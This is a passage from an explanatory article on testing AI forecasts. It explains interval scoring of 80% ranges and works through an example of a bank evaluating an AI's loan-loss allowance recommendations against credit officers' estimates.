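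The record should contain the numbers and formulas that produced the result, because a written explanation may not describe them accurately. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that models sometimes cited the same passage as evidence for opposite conclusions. If the assumptions are in a working spreadsheet, a reviewer can change one and see how the result changes.

### Scoring a range

An AI system can also give a range for each estimate with little extra work. A tester could count how often the ranges contain the outcome, but a forecaster can cheat this test. It could hit an 80% target by giving ranges so wide that they are almost certain to contain the outcome in eight cases out of ten, and ranges so narrow that they are almost certain to miss it in the other two.

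The interval score prevents this by counting both the width of the range and the size of any miss. For an 80% range, it is:

interval score = width + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

Lower is better. The 10 comes from dividing 2 by the 20% chance that the outcome falls outside. Suppose one forecaster gives a range of 90 to 110 and another gives 70 to 130:

| Outcome | Score for 90 to 110 | Score for 70 to 130 |
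|---|---|---|
| 105 | 20 | 60 |
| 115 | 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 | 60 |

The narrow range wins by 40 points when it is right and loses by 10 points when it misses by 5.

A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest range. Raising the top of the range by 1 adds 1 to the penalty for width, but cuts the penalty for missing by 10 if the outcome is at least 1 above the old top. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score only while the chance of an outcome above it is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so the best range has a 10% chance of an outcome on each side and an 80% chance of one inside it.

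### A combined test for loan-loss allowances

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI system can recommend allowances for bad loans. The bank fixes the model version and saves every input and output. For each pool of loans, the AI gives the expected losses over the next year, an 80% range and its assumptions. The bank hides these figures from loan officers in a random half of its branches and grades the AI only on those branches, so that officers can't change the outcomes by acting on the AI's advice.

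The small-business loans in these branches total 500 million. The AI expects 4% of that amount to default and the bank to lose 40% of what defaults:

500 million × 0.04 × 0.40 = 8.0 million

Code checks the parts with one right answer, such as whether the loan balances match the accounts. The bank then runs the case ten times and gets recommendations with a standard deviation of 0.4 million. Averaging five runs would reduce that to about 0.18 million.

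Next, the bank adds management's provisional figure to the files. The AI recommends 7.2 million on average when that figure is 6 million, and 8.9 million when it is 10 million. The borrowers are the same, so the AI is anchoring on management's figure, much as auditors may. The bank removes the figure from the files before continuing.

Five credit officers then set an allowance for the same pool, without seeing the AI's answer or one another's. They choose 7.5, 8.5, 9.0, 9.5 and 11.0 million. The AI's 8.0 million is within this range, which makes it plausible but not necessarily right, as with the practice ranges for valuations. The officer who chose 9.0 million recorded the same 4% default rate as the AI, but expected to lose 45% of the defaulted amount instead of 40%. The bank can compare both loss rates with its past recoveries straight away.

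A year later, the bank compares the AI with the officers' middle estimates on four pools, in millions:

| Pool | AI estimate and range | Officers' estimate and range | Actual loss | AI interval score | Officers' interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.8) | 2.4 (1.8 to 3.2) | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Car loans | 5.0 (4.2 to 6.0) | 5.5 (4.0 to 7.5) | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Small businesses | 8.0 (7.0 to 9.5) | 9.0 (6.5 to 12.0) | 10.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
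| Commercial property | 6.0 (5.2 to 7.0) | 7.5 (5.0 to 11.0) | 6.4 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Total | 21.0 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

The AI has the better interval score because its ranges are narrower. But its estimate was too low for every pool, and an allowance based on its figures would have fallen short by 3.5 million, or 14% of actual losses. The officers' total was almost exactly right because their errors cancelled out. Since the allowance has to cover the total, the bank should keep using the officers' figures for now and find out why the AI's were too low.

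The saved assumptions help with this. For small businesses, 4% of the loans defaulted, as both the AI and the officer expected, but the bank lost 50.5% of the defaulted amount. The AI was therefore wrong about recoveries rather than defaults. One year of results from four pools is too little evidence to tell whether it always makes this mistake, especially since a fall in property prices could have reduced recoveries in all four.

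Reviewers check a random sample of 30 of the AI's loan files for anything it overlooked. Ignoring a missed payment counts as an error even if the borrower later repays. If they find no errors in the 30 files, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

When the developer releases a new version, the bank can repeat the code checks, the ten runs and the test with management's figure in a day. It can also compare the new version's answers with those the officers have already given. But it can't reliably test the new version by running it on last year's files and scoring it against last year's losses, because the training data may include news of the fall in property prices. The bank therefore has to start a new record of predictions.
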